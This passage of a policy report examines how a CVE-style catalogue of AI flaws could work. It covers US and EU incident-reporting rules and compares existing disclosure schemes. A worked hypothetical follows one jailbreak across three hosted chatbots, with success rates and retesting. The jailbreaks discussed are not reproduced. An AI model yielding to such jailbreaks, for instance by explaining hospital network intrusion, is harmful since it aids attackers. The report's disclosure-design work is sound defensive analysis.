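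In February 2026, CISA's Nick Andersen said the AI-ISAC was the subject of an "ongoing policy dialogue" and that he knew of no completion date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). No launch had been announced by early December. IT-ISAC, the information technology industry's own center, argued in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* that existing centers should share this information. IT-ISAC has an interest in that outcome, but a bank that already gets warnings from one center may well prefer not to join another.

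The government has moved faster on ordinary software. Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 told the Treasury to form a voluntary clearinghouse within 30 days, working with the NSA, CISA and others. The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists its tasks as coordinating the search for software vulnerabilities, confirming them and helping distribute patches. The White House announced the resulting group in July. Its members include AI developers, some of which release open models, and providers of essential services, according to Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). The clearinghouse uses AI to find flaws in software, so the tasks in the order don't cover jailbreaks or biased models.

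Reporting by AI developers themselves is still under discussion. On 12 November 2026, a federal AI task force discussed national standards for how developers report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information, but it adopted no rule (EconoTimes, *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting*, 2026). CISA, which has the closest ties to CVE, was missing from the public discussions about the task force. In *As the White House touts its AI task force*, Geller (2026) reports that experts worry the group could struggle to work with critical infrastructure operators without CISA.

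The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies from liability for some exchanges of information about cyber threats, is due to expire on 11 December 2026. The law probably covers sharing information about a jailbreak that attackers use for hacking, but not about a flaw such as bias. The task force has discussed how to let companies report attacks without fear of legal consequences.

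### Reporting duties in Europe

The European Union has gone further by making some reports compulsory. Article 73 of its AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, to report serious incidents to national authorities, normally within 15 days of learning of them. This requirement was due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules for high-risk systems, which would delay much of the requirement's practical effect.

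Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The Commission gained the power to enforce this duty a year later.

Both duties concern serious incidents, so they generally don't cover a jailbreak that a researcher discovers before anyone is hurt. The reports go to authorities, and the law doesn't require a developer to warn its competitors. FLARE-AI doesn't currently produce reports in the form that European regulators require, although its developers could add this.

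### Objections to shared reporting

A store of unfixed flaws would be valuable to criminals. FLARE-AI reduces this danger by not keeping copies of reports, but each recipient keeps one, so a report sent to ten organizations could leak from any of them. CVE records pose less risk because they are short and don't have to explain how to carry out an attack. A catalogue of AI flaws could likewise publish a number, the affected models and a brief description, and leave the exact prompts with the finder and the developers. That should work for most flaws, but jailbreaks are harder because a good description may be enough to recreate one and developers may never fix it completely. The most dangerous ones are probably best kept to private channels such as the Frontier Model Forum's.

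People will also disagree about what counts as a flaw. At DEF CON, whether some answers were harmful depended on what the user wanted them for, and pictures of religious figures can be taboo in one culture and celebrated in another. Judging a model by its model card avoids some of these arguments, but gives the developer a lot of control over the outcome. FLARE-AI accepts every kind of flaw and leaves recipients to sort them out. A catalogue could combine the two approaches by letting anyone report anything, but giving official numbers only to flaws that contradict a model card or a widely accepted rule. It could also mark some records as "disputed", as CVE already does.

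The cost would fall hardest on small developers. Longpre and colleagues warn that large organizations will find it easier to connect their systems to FLARE-AI. A small company could accept reports by email, but someone would still have to read them, and the review at DEF CON needed specialists in law, security and AI. McGregor and colleagues suggest that a developer unable to judge reports about a particular use should forbid that use. This rule would be severe for a start-up, but sensible if the use is medical advice. Several small companies could also share a team of reviewers, if they or a government paid for it.

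Competition between developers is the hardest problem to design around. A company gains little by helping a rival fix its model, and may fear that the rival will publicize the flaw. FLARE-AI avoids this problem by letting the finder notify everyone herself. That works for an independent researcher, but not for someone who has signed a non-disclosure agreement to take part in a bounty program. It also doesn't address flaws found by a developer's own staff, who know the model best and can test it most thoroughly. Under all of these proposals, a developer could fix such a flaw in its own model and leave its competitors to find it.

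## The cases compared

Almost all existing ways of handling flaws in AI systems are voluntary, but they differ in who pays, who decides and what the public can see.

| Case | Who pays | Who decides | Who must take part | What it records | Public record | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MITRE's AI assurance pilots | MITRE, whose income is mostly federal | Whoever is buying or building the system | Nobody | Risks of one system in one use | Summaries | Weaknesses found, including in a microscope; no known change to a purchase |
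| ATLAS | MITRE, with private money for Secure AI | MITRE | Nobody | Methods of attack and example cases | Yes, except confidential incident reports | 101 techniques by May 2026; no measured effect on safety |
| CVE | CISA for the central work, CNAs for their own | The CNA, then a Root in a dispute | Nobody, but CNAs must follow the rules | Vulnerabilities in named products | Yes | 48,171 records in 2025; effect on patching untested |
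| CVE's pilot for AI companies | CISA and the companies | The supplier's CNA first, then the AI company | Nobody | Bugs that AI finds in other organizations' software | Yes | None published |
| CERT/CC's note on eight chatbots | CISA | CERT/CC | Nobody | Two jailbreaks, the affected services and notification dates | Yes | Some services changed, but the note does not name them |
| CAISI's test of ChatGPT Agent | The US government for the test, OpenAI for the fix | OpenAI | Nobody | Two security vulnerabilities | OpenAI's summary | Fixed within one business day |
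| Restrictions on Claude Fable 5 | The US government and Anthropic | The Commerce Department | Anthropic | One jailbreak | Partly | New classifier blocked the technique in over 99% of cases |
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Member companies | Member companies | Nobody | Vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities | No | None published |
| FLARE-AI | Its research team | The finder picks recipients, who decide what to do | Nobody | Any AI flaw | No | People can use the form; effect on fixes unknown |
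| Incident reporting under the EU's AI Act | Companies and regulators | Regulators | Providers of high-risk systems and of the most capable models | Serious incidents | No | Too early to judge |

Government requirements have been narrow so far. Neither the Commerce Department's order on Fable 5 nor the EU's reporting rules required other developers to check their models for the same flaw.

Public evidence of a repair is strongest in the two cases where CAISI could test the product directly, and each of those involved a single company. No case has produced a public account of how several companies each repaired a flaw they shared, which a version of CVE for AI models would have to provide.

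### One jailbreak in three hosted models

Suppose three companies, Alder, Birch and Cedar, each run a hosted chatbot. A researcher discovers a prompt that gets all three chatbots to explain how to break into a hospital's network. It works in 30% of attempts on Alder's model, 12% on Birch's and 4% on Cedar's. Alder and Birch are CNAs, but Cedar is not.

CVE's reporting arrangements would mostly work. Every CNA has to publish a contact address and its disclosure policy, so the researcher knows where to write at Alder and Birch, though she has to find Cedar's address herself. Her report needs more detail than one about a software bug, because the jailbreak works only some of the time. If Cedar's engineers try the prompt 20 times, they have a 44% chance of getting only refusals and rejecting an honest report. They would need 74 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once. She should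 tell them how many times she tried the prompt, how often it worked, and on which dates and settings.

A jailbreak that exposes nobody's data would normally fail CVE's scope check, because CNAs would decide that it is not a vulnerability. CNAs might also disagree with one another, since the CVE Program's rules largely leave the decision to each supplier. If Alder considered the jailbreak a breach of its security policy and Birch did not, the same prompt could get a CVE record for Alder's chatbot but not for Birch's.

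Cattell and colleagues describe two earlier cases in which similar flaws in security products that use machine learning had different outcomes. One flaw let attackers build a copy of a Proofpoint model and received a CVE identifier. The other let them get past Cylance's malware detector and received a CERT/CC note but no CVE identifier. A catalogue of AI flaws would need a wider definition that clearly covers safety policies.

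If such a catalogue existed and otherwise copied CVE's rules, its numbering would need a small change. The three models share no code, and each company can fix its own without the others, so under CVE's rules the jailbreak would get three numbers. Someone who looked up Birch's number might not learn that the other two chatbots had the same problem. The catalogue could solve this by giving the jailbreak one number, with a separate entry under it for each company.

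Reworded versions of the prompt are harder to number, because Birch may not know whether its fix stops a rewording until it has tested that rewording. CVE assigns a single number by default in uncertain cases, which would be sensible here too.

The private period could work if someone coordinated it. The CVE Program does not set its length or require a particular disclosure policy, so the companies could agree on 90 days. Google researchers gave OpenAI 90 days before publishing an attack on ChatGPT, according to Cattell and colleagues. Hosting helps a little, because attackers cannot compare the old and new versions of a hosted model to work out what the company fixed.

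However, Alder might add a filter in a day while Cedar needs weeks to retrain its model, and the researcher would have to negotiate with both. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on vulnerability disclosure, argues that universal jailbreaks are coordination problems rather than one supplier's bugs. The researcher would need a coordinator such as CERT/CC, because assigning a number does not provide one.

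CVE's way of recording fixes needs the biggest change. A record should list fixed versions, which assumes that a version either has the bug or does not. Suppose Alder retrains its model and the jailbreak's success rate falls from 30% to 2%. That is an improvement, but someone who makes 50 attempts still has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once, unless Alder blocks the account first.

CVE's rules let a CNA either assign a new number to the part of a vulnerability that an incomplete fix leaves or keep it under the old number. Neither choice would show how much Alder had improved. The record should give the attack's success rate before and after the fix, the number of attempts and who made them. Even if Alder refused 100 attempts in a row, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

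Suppose Birch stops the jailbreak completely in May, then switches to a faster model in June without telling anyone, and the jailbreak works again. Under CVE's rules, a record can identify affected products by date, so it could list two affected periods even though customers never see a version number. But someone would have to notice that the jailbreak had returned. Storing the samples and rerunning them, as Cattell and colleagues propose, would reveal this if Birch published the results or let an outsider run the tests.

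A published notice could work without revealing the prompt, but other researchers could not check it. An independent tester who had the prompt would need to confirm the notice.

Some jailbreaks may be too dangerous to announce, and CVE cannot list them because a CNA must not assign a number to a vulnerability that it expects to stay private. Companies that wanted to discuss such a jailbreak under a common name would need a separate, confidential list.

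Customers would get the least from the record because they have nothing to install, though they could at least learn that from CVE's label for hosted services. A business that had built its own product on Birch's model could add a filter or turn off some of the product's tools. But the hospital whose network the attacker wants to enter may not use any of the three chatbots, in which case the record would not help it. Other AI developers could make the most use of the record by testing their own models, but they would also need the prompt.

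A severity score might not help these developers much to decide how urgently to act. When auditors independently scored ordinary vulnerabilities for the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST's Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026), their scores were consistent only 12% of the time. NIST replied that its own analysts train for several months and that it double-checks every score. Jailbreaks would probably be harder to score than ordinary bugs, because the harm depends on what else an attacker could use.

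### Who could run the catalogue

Five kinds of organization could run a catalogue of AI flaws, and each has at least one serious weakness.

| Steward | Access to company secrets | Independence from the companies | Secure funding | Foreign trust | Power to compel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FFRDC, such as MITRE | Good for data the government holds, otherwise by agreement | Strong | Depends on its sponsor | Limited | None |
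| Government agency, such as CISA or CAISI | By agreement, unless a law requires it | Strong, but exposed to politics | Depends on budgets and contracts | Weakest | Some, if the law provides it |
| Industry body, such as the Frontier Model Forum | Best, among its members | Weakest | Good while members keep paying | Mixed | Only what members accept |
| University center, such as CERT/CC | By agreement, helped by its experience with suppliers | Strong | Depends on government sponsors | Somewhat better than an agency's | None |
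| International body | Weakest at first | Strong, if no company dominates | Safer with several payers, but slow to arrange | Strongest | Only through member governments |

The Forum's members already have an agreement for sharing sensitive information, while any other steward would have to negotiate one. But they would be judging flaws in their own models, and companies outside the Forum would have little reason to trust them.

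A university center can also be an FFRDC. CERT/CC is part of Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers* (2020), by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), lists the institute among the Pentagon's ten FFRDCs. CERT/CC therefore has much the same legal form as MITRE's centers and also relies on American sponsors. Its advantage for this job is its long experience of contacting suppliers about flaws they have in common.

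An international body would be easiest for foreign governments to accept. It could also publish its budget and the status of its intellectual property from the start, something the Institute for Security and Technology notes CVE has not done. It would have more trouble persuading American companies to hand over unfixed jailbreaks, particularly if export-control law restricted what they could send abroad.

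The power to compel also has a drawback. After the Fable 5 case, a company might prefer to report a jailbreak to a body that could only publish a notice.

### What auditors found

GAO's reviews of FFRDCs are more favorable to MITRE's technical work than to the government's supervision of it. GAO (2025) examined a legally required cybersecurity assessment that MITRE had carried out for the Department of Veterans Affairs. It found that MITRE had met the law's requirements and had chosen five suitable systems to examine.

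GAO's 2020 report is the most useful evidence on access to company secrets. FFRDC researchers working for the Pentagon used to need permission from each contractor whose data they wanted to see, usually through a non-disclosure agreement. Some databases held data from hundreds of contractors, which made certain studies impractical. In December 2017, the Pentagon began a three-year pilot that let researchers skip the separate agreements. Six FFRDCs enrolled 33 projects, including one from MITRE's center. The centers with completed projects in GAO's sample said the access had improved their analysis.

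An AI developer should not expect the same arrangement to work for jailbreaks. The pilot covered data the Pentagon already held, whereas the records that would show how often people had used a jailbreak are on the developer's own servers. The Pentagon also had no process to ensure the centers protected the data. It had left details of some required protections out of its agreements, and some centers were not certifying financial disclosure forms every year as they had promised.

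GAO had raised a related concern in 2008, when it found that Homeland Security's rules on personal conflicts of interest among FFRDC employees were not specific enough. The department may have tightened them since, but a company would still want to see the current rules before giving MITRE a jailbreak that competitors could use to embarrass the company.

Homeland Security has also known little about how well its FFRDCs perform. According to GAO's *Federal Research Centers* (2024), the department based its annual assessments of their work entirely on surveys of the officials who had ordered it. For the center that runs CVE, officials returned 35 of 42 surveys in fiscal 2021, but only 23 of 50 in fiscal 2023. The department did not check whether the officials who did not reply had different opinions. From fiscal 2022, it stopped analyzing written comments in its annual assessments, although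 the comments could have explained low ratings.

MITRE won the contract for that center in a 2009 competition. The department renewed it without competition in 2014 and 2020, then raised the ceiling of the 2020 contract from $862 million to $1.42 billion in 2023. The Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* lists noncompetitive awards and weak oversight as long-running concerns, along with "mission creep", in which centers gradually take on work beyond their original purpose.

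Keeping the same operator for decades has probably made CVE more stable, and none of this shows that MITRE ran the program badly. But the department had no recent rival bid to compare with MITRE's work, and its surveys were a poor substitute for one. The department accepted all eight of GAO's recommendations.

Direct control by an agency has not worked better. NIST runs the National Vulnerability Database itself, but contract analysts add the scores and product data. Their contract lapsed in February 2024 and the work almost stopped, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General. NIST promised to clear the backlog by the end of September 2024, but it grew from about 13,000 vulnerabilities in June 2024 to more than 27,000 by the end of 2025. NIST had no strategic plan for the database, and its analysts did not promptly process 34% of a group of vulnerabilities that attackers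 were already exploiting.

CISA called the April 2025 scare over the CVE program a "contract administration issue". NIST has had the same trouble even with a database it runs itself.

### What MITRE did and what the CNAs did

MITRE's legal form explains only part of CVE's reach. MITRE staff run the central systems and assign CVE IDs to bugs that no other CNA covers, but the other CNAs write most of the records.

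MITRE's staff cannot easily replace those CNAs. At the CVE Program's forum in July 2026, Daniel Larson of CISA said that last-resort CNAs sometimes have to decide on a number without complete technical information. They depend on suppliers to check the findings, and overloaded suppliers may not do so in time. AI tools also find bugs in abandoned projects, where it can be unclear who should assign the number.

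CVE's rules let last-resort CNAs save effort by not notifying suppliers that are not CNAs. This may be reasonable when the finder has already written to the supplier, but if an AI catalogue copied the rule, Cedar might first learn about its jailbreak from the public record.

A catalogue of AI flaws would therefore need developers to do the work that CNAs do for software. CVE attracts suppliers partly by giving them the first chance to number and describe their own vulnerabilities. An AI catalogue could give developers the same chance, and a developer that declined it would risk having CERT/CC describe its flaws instead.

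CVE's penalties would be harder to copy. In September 2026, the CVE Board began planning escalating steps for CNAs that break the rules, from a notice and retraining to possible removal. If the Board removes a software supplier, outsiders can still test copies of its product and write the records. An AI catalogue that expelled Birch would lose the only organization that knew when Birch's model had changed.

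A new steward could fairly quickly hire staff to do MITRE's part of the work, but recruiting the developers would probably take much longer, as recruiting CNAs did for CVE.
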